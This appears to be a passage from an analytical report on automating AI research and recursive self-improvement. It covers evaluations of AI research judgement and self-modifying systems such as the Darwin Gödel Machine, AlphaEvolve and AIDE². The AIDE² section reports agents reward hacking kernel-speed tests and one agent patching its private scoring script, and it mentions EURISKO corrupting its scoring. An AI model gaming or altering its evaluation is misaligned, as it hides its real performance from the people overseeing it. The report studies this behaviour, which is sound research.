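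Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's mistakes. Sol made most of the same ones. It did find real data that had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one it chose.

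Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and each had already answered the question in a different way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report instead that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. But more time or money would probably not have fixed these two papers, since the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents left much of their budget unused.

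An older Claude model had succeeded at the supervision problem, so the model's capability alone doesn't explain the difference in outcome. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the supervision experiment got quick scores. Each training run took less than two hours, and a failed idea received a low score. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves how much a failed test proved. But the supervision experiment also used nine agents instead of one, people had given them different directions to explore, and the budget was larger. Repeating that experiment with the scores hidden would show how much of the success depended on them.

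### What research judgement includes

Research judgement, choosing what to pursue and reading the results correctly, covers several decisions:

- which question to work on
- which of several ideas is most likely to succeed
- what experiment would settle the matter
- how far to believe a result
- when to stop, because the work is good enough or the approach is hopeless

Most measurements of judgement cover only one or two of these. Anthropic's best-known study measures judgement about the next step in a problem that somebody has already chosen.

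### Anthropic's 129 moments

Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude were investigating an open-ended question, such as why a model scored poorly on a test. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models each session up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's step was better. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

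Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The 64% therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The study gives no score for a second researcher who saw the same moments, so it's hard to say whether 64% is impressive.

A second set of 127 moments, in which the researcher's step had already been strong, gives a very different result. There the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The two figures can be combined. If a fraction *p* of all decisions are detours, the share of decisions on which the model does better is

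0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

The model does better on half of a researcher's decisions only when the share that are detours, *p*, is 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. If a quarter are detours, the model does better on 31% of all decisions. The estimate is rough because real sessions also contain middling decisions, and "not better" may include ties.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, and treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about six points, so the improvement is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Part of it may also come from the judge, which could favour answers that resemble its own, as those of newer Claude models may do more closely. Anthropic's check for bias, the strong moments, rules out a judge that always favours a model's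 suggestion, but not one that favours some Claude models over others.

Nobody carried out the proposed steps either. The judge knew which direction had eventually worked and could reward proposals that pointed that way. An equally good but different route might have looked worse, because the session contained no evidence of where it would have led. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and says the set is not a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement.

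### Predicting which idea will work

Forecasting is easier to test fairly, because somebody has already run the experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which one works better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules, where the better one succeeds more often. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, even with a tool that retrieved related papers.

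The paper attributes this to poor elicitation, meaning that nobody had drawn out an ability the models could have. People develop a sense for which ideas will work over years of experience, and a model might develop it faster by reading many papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tries to teach this sense directly. It collects pairs of competing ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tunes small models with 8 billion parameters to predict which idea in each pair scored higher.

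Leaderboards are a biased source for this purpose. They mostly list methods that worked well enough to publish, while a researcher also has to avoid ideas that fail and never appear in print. Later methods tend to beat earlier ones, so a model could do well by recognising which idea sounds newer, unless the test controls for that. The task also supplies the goal and both ideas, so it does not test whether a model can come up with them. Results for o3 are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

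The supervision experiment gives some evidence about more recent models. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to try. This worked much worse than letting the agents come up with ideas as they went. The prewritten ideas clustered in a few areas, and many that sounded principled didn't work. Claude apparently couldn't tell which ones would work until it had run something. Wen and colleagues question how much this matters, since their agents made up for it by trying many different things.

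### One skill or several?

The evidence suggests that judgement is several skills, and that current models have some of them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents proposed hypotheses much like the experts' own. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts, and one agent caught a statistical error that had briefly appeared to reverse its finding. But the agents were bad at deciding how much evidence was enough, telling a fatal objection from a minor one, and starting again when they should have, and a single ability would not normally produce such uneven results.

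Kirgis and colleagues list five failures: poor judgement about the standard for publishable research, uncreative responses to problems, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and drifting away from instructions. These don't necessarily reflect five separate skills. Dropping a good hypothesis after a tiny test, claiming that no detector exists after six failures, and declaring a rejected paper finished could all come from accepting weak evidence as conclusive. Some of the collaborators instead attribute the failures to faulty logic or an inability to let go of an early belief. Two papers aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

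*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, divides the setting of research directions differently, into choosing what deserves evaluation and then verifying whether an idea worked. The forecasting tests and the 129 moments concern verification or something close to it. None of these studies measures how well a model chooses the question, because people supplied the problem every time.

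### Why judgement is harder to train than coding

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a reliable way to grade each one. Coding offers both, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, usually within minutes. Post-training is slower but also ends in a score, so *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) can generate post-training tasks in bulk and use records of agents' work on them to train a model to do post-training.

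A research project is far more expensive to grade. Ten thousand attempts on the scale of those Kirgis and colleagues set up would cost up to $30 million in model use alone, and an expert would need to spend days reading each result.

The grades would also be noisy, because good ideas often fail and bad ones sometimes succeed by luck. If one researcher's ideas succeed 20% of the time and another's 10%, an observer would need about 200 ideas from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, rerunning a function's tests normally gives the same result.

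Most information about bad choices is also missing. A researcher who picks one of five ideas learns nothing about the other four, and journals rarely publish dead ends. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers could help because they record every failed attempt, and later models could train on those records. The records would still reflect the problems and scores people gave the agents.

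A model could also do the grading. The AI reviewers' consistent rejections might mean that models can recognise poor research before they can produce good research, in which case the reviewers could supply the reward. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The copy of the model that reviewed the drafts was also too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. And a model trained against such a reviewer may learn to raise its scores without improving the research. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they aren't. They also find that systems which reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges.

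Some parts of research judgement should be easier to train than others. Training a model to predict which of two ideas will work better can use thousands of pairs that people have already tested, because the answers are known. Deciding whether a result is noise could also be trainable, since anyone can generate data in which the truth is known. Choosing the question is the hardest part to reward, because a question's value may depend on what other researchers do with the answer years later.

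## Systems that rewrite AI code toward a fixed score

Research is hard to automate when nobody can grade it quickly. Some systems avoid this problem by working only on AI code that a program can score. They propose a change, test it and use the score to decide what to build on. These systems produce better AI code, so it is doubtful that they are just coding tools, although people decided in advance what counts as better.

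The systems differ in what they may change, which could be a harness, a training script, a model's weights or the search method itself. They also differ in whether improving the code makes the system better at finding further improvements. If it doesn't, the improvements accumulate without compounding.

### A machine that must prove its changes are useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the oldest and boldest of these designs, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous formulas refer to themselves.

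The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its builders know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is the score. In the standard case it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

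The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace all of the code, including the proof searcher.

Under this condition, a rewrite has to beat the value of waiting as well as the present code, because a machine that leaves its code alone continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

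Some rewrites could be modest. For example, if the fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30, the machine may be able to prove that it should set off now and plan the details of the route later. Others could be drastic, such as spending 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. The machine could even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one, so the score its builders chose constrains any later score.

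In theory, the Gödel machine fully qualifies as an AI designer. It also accounts for further gains, because its proof about a rewrite must cover the effect on future rewrites.

### Why later systems test instead

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some real improvements, and one with limited time must also ignore those it can't prove soon enough.

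In practice, nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change to a coding agent will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that lets the agent run tests. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may not help, because a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The result depends on how a model with billions of parameters responds to the tool and on which bug reports arrive. Trying the agent on a hundred bug reports at least gives an estimate.

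A test covers much less than a proof. It measures how an agent performs on particular tasks today, but does not directly measure how good that agent will be at finding its next improvement. Zhang and colleagues build a coding agent that modifies a coding agent, and they fill this gap by assuming that an agent with a better coding score will also be better at modifying itself.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

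Their system starts with one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a command line and an editor that can only show or replace whole files. In the run on SWE-bench, the test of repairing real software, each cycle has five steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive, the collection of all working agents so far. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance.
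2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature, such as an editor that can replace a single passage.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it then scores above 40% and is among the best two agents in the archive, it gets another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

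The run had 80 cycles and took about two weeks. The agents developed a finer editor, learned to make several attempts at a task, and used another model to pick the best. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), which analyses the published results without rerunning the system, points out that two agents tried to add finer editing, and that one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The proposal evidently mattered less here than how well the agent carried it out.

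Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions. The table shows the best scores on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
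| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from only 50 tasks, which also served to select the winner. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. On the full benchmark, the original agent scored 14.2% and the best evolved agent scored 30.7%, still more than double.

The archive helped. The line of agents that led to the winner on SWE-bench included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line.

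### Did the better agents make better changes?

The closest test of this is the version in which the original agent makes every change. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained there didn't require self-improvement. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11. On Polyglot, 14 points didn't require self-improvement, and letting the improved agents do the editing added another 10.

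These numbers allow a crude estimate of the feedback gain *k*. In the example of the compiler that compiles itself, the total gain is the gain without feedback divided by 1 − *k*. Applied here, that gives

*k* = 1 − 19/30 ≈ 0.37 on SWE-bench

*k* = 1 − 14/24 ≈ 0.42 on Polyglot

Both are well below 1, which would mean that the process levels off. The estimate is weak evidence because it treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain and assumes that 80 cycles were enough for the process to settle. Zhang and colleagues describe repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

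Self-modification didn't raise the share of children that could still edit code without an archive to provide good parents. In the full system, the share was 51.3%, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing, so the improved agents seem to have broken their children less often. But it was also 32.5% when the latest working agent was always the parent, although those agents were modifying themselves too.

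The system could not change its archive, its rule for choosing parents, its benchmarks or its model's weights. The fixed weights were the most important limit. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, 80 cycles raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original harness gave 35.6%, and the evolved harness added only 1.2 points to that.

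On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the original harness and 59.5% in the evolved one, so a good harness can greatly improve a new model's score. The Darwin Gödel Machine designs AI in the sense that it designs harnesses, but it has no part in making the models it uses to design them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script, which would be much more expensive.

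Later systems loosen some of the other restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning all of its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45% but its descendants never pass 46%, while another scores 35% and has descendants that reach 55%. This method rates the second agent as the better parent despite its lower score. It comes closer to measuring whether gains lead to further gains, but it requires producing the descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

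### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system for improving programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually poor program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. Gemini models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve can't change the evaluator, and it doesn't edit its own search method or model weights.

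Its most relevant result concerns Gemini's training. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one important kernel (a small routine that runs constantly on the chips) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The change could affect only a small part of the training. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of the time, or about 19% less. If that reduced total training time by 1%, the routine originally took up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

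As Google DeepMind says, AlphaEvolve has helped train the models that underlie it, so it is part of a recursive loop, but a weak one. A faster kernel does the same calculation as before, so the next Gemini arrives slightly sooner or gets slightly more training for the same money. It gets better at finding faster kernels only through that small saving. An optimizing compiler has the same limitation.

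AlphaEvolve has made less routine discoveries, including a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for that case dated from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These results all required an evaluator, and writing one can be most of the work. Google DeepMind says it set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. Yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards needed to guide it to valid solutions.

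Both accounts are probably right. Some problems come with their own score, such as packing as many spheres as possible around a central one. For others, people have to work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt at a score, which takes research judgement. AlphaEvolve is therefore best described as an unusually powerful coding tool that AI designers can use.

### Autoresearch

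Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is simpler, with no population of programs or archive of failures. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues describe its method in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) as repeatedly editing a single piece of code and keeping each edit that improves a validation metric, a score on data outside the training set.

Autoresearch's method resembles Anthropic's task of speeding up a training program, except that it aims for a better score instead of a shorter running time. It is also the method most likely to get stuck, because it discards bad changes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that some good changes come only after a bad one.

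Autoresearch does part of an AI designer's job, but the agent is separate from the training script it edits. A better script can therefore produce a better researcher only if somebody uses it to train the agent's successor.

### A research agent that rewrites research agents

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², the system that comes closest to an AI designer. It works directly on an agent's ability to do AI R&D, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine improves at repairing software, on the assumption that this makes it better at AI development.

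It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a way of measuring it, and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries out changes, sees a public score for each, and finally submits one solution. A separate program scores that solution on private data the agent never sees. The average private score over all tasks is the agent's grade:

*g*(*a*) = (private score on task 1 + … + private score on task *T*) / *T*

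In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best agent so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it. The tasks include training models, writing fast heuristics for puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade simply by using more resources.

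The outer agent may rewrite the research agent's harness, including how that agent searches and what it keeps in memory. It may not change the models (Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one), the budgets, or the rule that the highest grade wins.

The main run lasted eight days. Of the 99 proposed rewrites, 7 were improvements, and they raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had worked on for two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs produced two and four improvements.

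Keeping the best of a hundred noisy grades can exaggerate progress, so Srikanth and colleagues compared the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them. In one, the agents had to improve the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem the run had not included. These are the company's own results, with its own product as the baseline, but they are good evidence that the improvements weren't only specific to the original tasks.

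Much of the improvement came from spending the budget better. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread its full history at every step. The final agent switches between five styles of solution, such as a cautious change or an aggressive rewrite, and reads a short summary instead. Its prompts were between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same money can buy more attempts. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that had merely been lucky, never changed a choice.

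### Could AIDE² cheat?

Any system that selects for a score may find ways to raise it without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by checking whether kernels that looked fast in isolation also made real training faster. The first agent cheated in about 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in about 12 (32%), and the production agent in about 15 (39%). The gap between the first and final agents suggests a real difference, but the three-case gap between the final and production agents could easily be luck.

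The final agent also changed part of the scoring. On one task, the private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it made the score less fixed than intended, and some of the rise in the grade may come from it. A system that can repair its scoring may also be able to corrupt it, as EURISKO did. This is another reason the outside benchmarks are better evidence.

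### The ignition test

In the main run, every improvement was to the research agent in the inner loop. The production agent did all the rewriting and never changed, much like the weakened version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent makes every change. The run therefore shows that an AI agent can repeatedly improve another agent, but not that the improved agent would have done the rewriting better.

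Srikanth and colleagues examined that separately in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, running each three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent.

The new agent seemed to get there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40. With three runs each, this could be chance, and the researchers call the test inconclusive, but more runs would have been too expensive. The new agent was at least not obviously worse at a job nobody had selected it for. But so far there is no good evidence that a rise in the grade was a step toward faster self-improvement, as it was supposed to be.

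### How closed are these loops?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems along two axes. One is the kind of improvement. A system may improve its behaviour during use (including its harness), its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The other is how far the loop is closed:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, the system gets its score automatically, but people check the outcome and decide whether to use it.
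- In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review.

The table applies this scheme to the five systems. The placements follow from the survey's definitions, and some are debatable.

| System | May change | Stays fixed | Who sets the score | Kind of improvement | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Anything, with a proof | Nothing in principle | Its builders, at the start | Any | Closed, in theory |
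| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Model, archive rules, benchmarks | Researchers who chose the benchmarks | Harness | Human on the loop |
| AlphaEvolve | A program the user supplies | Evaluator, search method | The user | Research process | Human on the loop |
| Autoresearch | One piece of code | Metric, editing agent | The person who sets it up | Research process | Human on the loop |
| AIDE² | Another agent's harness | Models, budgets, selection rule | Weco's researchers | Harness and research process | Human on the loop |

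People chose the tasks for all four working systems, which can look closed while they run because none needs a person to approve each step. People also decide afterwards whether to use the results. Google's engineers put the faster kernel into Gemini's training, while Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in isolated environments and didn't deploy them.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish mainly between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded, as are the four working systems discussed here. The Gödel machine is harder to classify because it could change all its machinery but could never adopt a new score that was unacceptable under the old one.

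### The objection to fixed scores

Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that such systems succeed because people have already done the hardest part, which is supplying the terms in which a solution can be written and a quick, reliable way to check it. Cao and Yang describe two abilities that current systems lack.

One is inventing concepts, which they call the vocabulary gap. They count a new concept as valuable only if it saves more code than it adds across a family of problems and lets the system solve some problems it previously couldn't within the same search budget. Suppose ten tasks each need a 100-line solution, and a new 50-line function shortens each solution to 60 lines. The total, including the function, falls from 1,000 lines to 650, which meets the first condition. The function meets the second if the system can now also solve tasks on which its search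 used to run out of time.

By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine arguably invents something. An agent writes its finer-grained editor once, uses it on every task, and then solves tasks that earlier agents could not. The invention is very modest, since programmers have had such editors for decades, but it suggests that the vocabulary gap is a matter of degree.

The objection is stronger for the other ability, judging whether a new idea is worth keeping. Cao and Yang call this problem the verifier gap. Sometimes the right test exists but is slow, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In harder cases, the existing test can't measure an idea's value at all. For instance, a score for translation quality wouldn't reflect a translation model's ability to write code, so a system guided only by that score might lose that ability.

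One proposed scale of autonomy ranks systems on four levels by how much each one supplies for itself. AlphaEvolve is on the second level, where a system can run its own cycle of proposals and tests but the terms and the test are fixed. The top level, where a system would invent new concepts and revise its own standards, is empty.

One remedy they propose is to keep seemingly useless ideas in case they turn out to matter later. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already does a little of this, as the two drops in score along the winning line show. However, the lower-scoring agents counted as useful only because their descendants eventually did well on the same benchmark.

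Despite the objection, work toward fixed scores can still be useful. It cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and people can always supply a new score when an old one is exhausted. But the objection suggests that progress by this route will depend on how quickly people can find scores worth improving, which took the mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve months. Letting the system choose its own score would avoid that delay but remove the main protection against cheating.

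### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in his early writing on self-improving AI. He expected a young AI to start by improving small parts of itself, with programmers supplying clear metrics for each part. An editing tool, a kernel and a way of summarising a history are examples of such parts.

Inventing and testing such parts belongs to the third of his four stages of understanding code. He had expected that a system without substantial general intelligence would never get past the first. Either he was wrong, or the language models inside these systems have more general intelligence than the term "coding tool" implies.

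He imagined a mind improving its own parts and did not foresee how the work would be divided. In the working systems, a model with frozen weights improves the code around it or the code of another system. Each better part would have made his young AI a little better at improving the next one. An evolved harness can also make a system better at further improvements, but the weights of the model inside it don't change.

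## Whether better AI requires new ideas or a general mind

The systems that rewrite AI code have so far found better harnesses, faster kernels and better training scripts, but nothing comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This limitation is serious if AI advances mainly through inventions of that size rather than through small improvements.

### The argument from incremental progress

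Clark, writing in May 2026, and Anthropic, a month later, both think that small repairs make up most of the work. Their argument runs like this:

1. AI advances mostly when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart.
2. AI systems can do this kind of work, or soon will.
3. AI systems could therefore keep improving AI without having any radical ideas.

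Clark accepts that incremental progress would be slower than progress from new insights. He gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor with no human involvement. He bases this forecast partly on the incremental argument and partly on his view that models may become creative enough to replace human researchers if scaling continues.

In May he saw only faint signs of that creativity. A team had given a Gemini model about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team found interesting. The evidence from mathematics has since become much stronger. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many of which a computer can check. But testing a new design for a language model requires a training run, unlike checking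 a proof.

Anthropic also makes the weaker claim that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement. It estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that and Claude did the rest, each researcher could direct far more projects.

This is a good argument for a large speed-up but not for one that keeps compounding. Once Claude does everything except choose the direction, a better Claude has nothing more to take over, and people still take as long to choose as they did before. The speed-up can then continue only if better models also help people choose. Anthropic has already met similar limits. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

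### How much came from the transformer

Researchers can test the first premise by working out where past gains came from. They usually measure a new method's gain by how much training compute it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10×. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to many small changes that accumulate.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of the period. Most of these improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together raised efficiency only 7.9×, compared with the 21.7×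 obtained by multiplying the individual gains.

The missing gains appeared when the researchers varied the amount of compute. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard language models before 2017, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew as both designs got more compute.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as *aC*^(−*α*) for LSTMs and *bC*^(−*β*) for transformers, where *C* is training compute. A transformer with compute *C*′ matches an LSTM with compute *C* when

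*bC*′^(−*β*) = *aC*^(−*α*)

Solving for *C*′ gives the transformer's advantage:

*C*/*C*′ = constant × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

If *α* and *β* are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If *β* is larger, the advantage grows with compute, even without improvements to the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured curves to the compute of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352× of this. Another 3.7× came from a correction in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

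(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to be extrapolated over about five more factors of ten in compute. It puts the transformer's advantage at 6.3× with 10¹⁵ operations and 26× with 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. If the true figure were 2.2, the advantage after five more tenfold increases would be less than half as large. The experiments also leave out data quality and everything after 2023, including models trained to reason at length. On some benchmarks, these models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

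Even with these doubts, the study separates two claims that are easy to confuse in the first premise. Clark and Anthropic are probably right about how researchers spend their time, since years of scaling and repair followed the transformer. The second claim, that progress doesn't depend much on large ideas, looks false because much of what the scaling yielded came from one idea.

The 2022 correction is a more encouraging case for them. It produced a 3.7× gain just by changing the ratio between two quantities that everyone was already adjusting. Finding it took a series of very expensive training runs but no new concept. An AI that could run experiments and read the results might well have found it if given the chips.

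### If most of the gain comes from compute

A different measurement seems to favour the incremental view. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. This suggests that secret techniques contribute little to the leading companies' performance. The finding is weaker evidence about how much ideas matter, because a design that every company uses can't explain the differences between their models.

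Coding agents can write training programs but can't manufacture chips, so faster coding may not bring fast progress if that progress depends on more compute. Gundlach and colleagues show how the usual measure of progress can mislead by imagining a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2× compared with ordinary transformers. Because the design never changes, the apparent progress comes entirely from the increase in compute.

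Epoch AI argues that if much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few ideas, then forecasts of recursive self-improvement that credit that progress to research effort overstate what automated researchers could achieve without more chips. But Epoch also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale. Better data is a more likely explanation.

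### Small gains that a program can find

The incremental argument is strongest for data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that few recent changes to algorithms had a massive impact, and that better data mattered far more than most of them. His main exceptions are "mid-training" and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and both depend heavily on data.

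In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction.

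The improvements in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, for example with a program that predicts which pages will help a model. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said automated researchers could simply test many such changes by training on different data and measuring the result. This point fits the second premise well.

The result may not carry over to frontier models. Patel and Han think that large models can absorb text of mixed quality, so careful filtering may help them less. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show. Filtering is also limited to a finite stock of text. Companies also pay experts to write examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the objection that this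 stops working once AI knows more than the experts, and concludes that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), found the same incremental pattern in a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Most records improved only modestly on the previous one, and together they amount to a gain of about 1.6× a year. The task is much like Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program, at which Claude already does very well. But the contest fixes the size of the model, so it can't reward an idea that helps only at larger scales, and its founder says some of the winning tricks probably won't work on larger models.

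Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, gives an example with prices. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat produces a model of similar ability for $73, roughly 600 times less. His rough guess at the causes is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Both models are transformers, so much improvement is possible without a new design. But Byrnes doubts that such improvement can continue indefinitely. For instance, a training program can't use more than 100% of a chip. He thinks people working on a given approach soon get close to the best it can do. If so, faster coders would mostly reach that limit sooner.

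### The objection that the design is wrong

Some researchers think that language models cannot reach general intelligence. If they are right, a perfect AI coder would only speed up work on a design that cannot achieve it.

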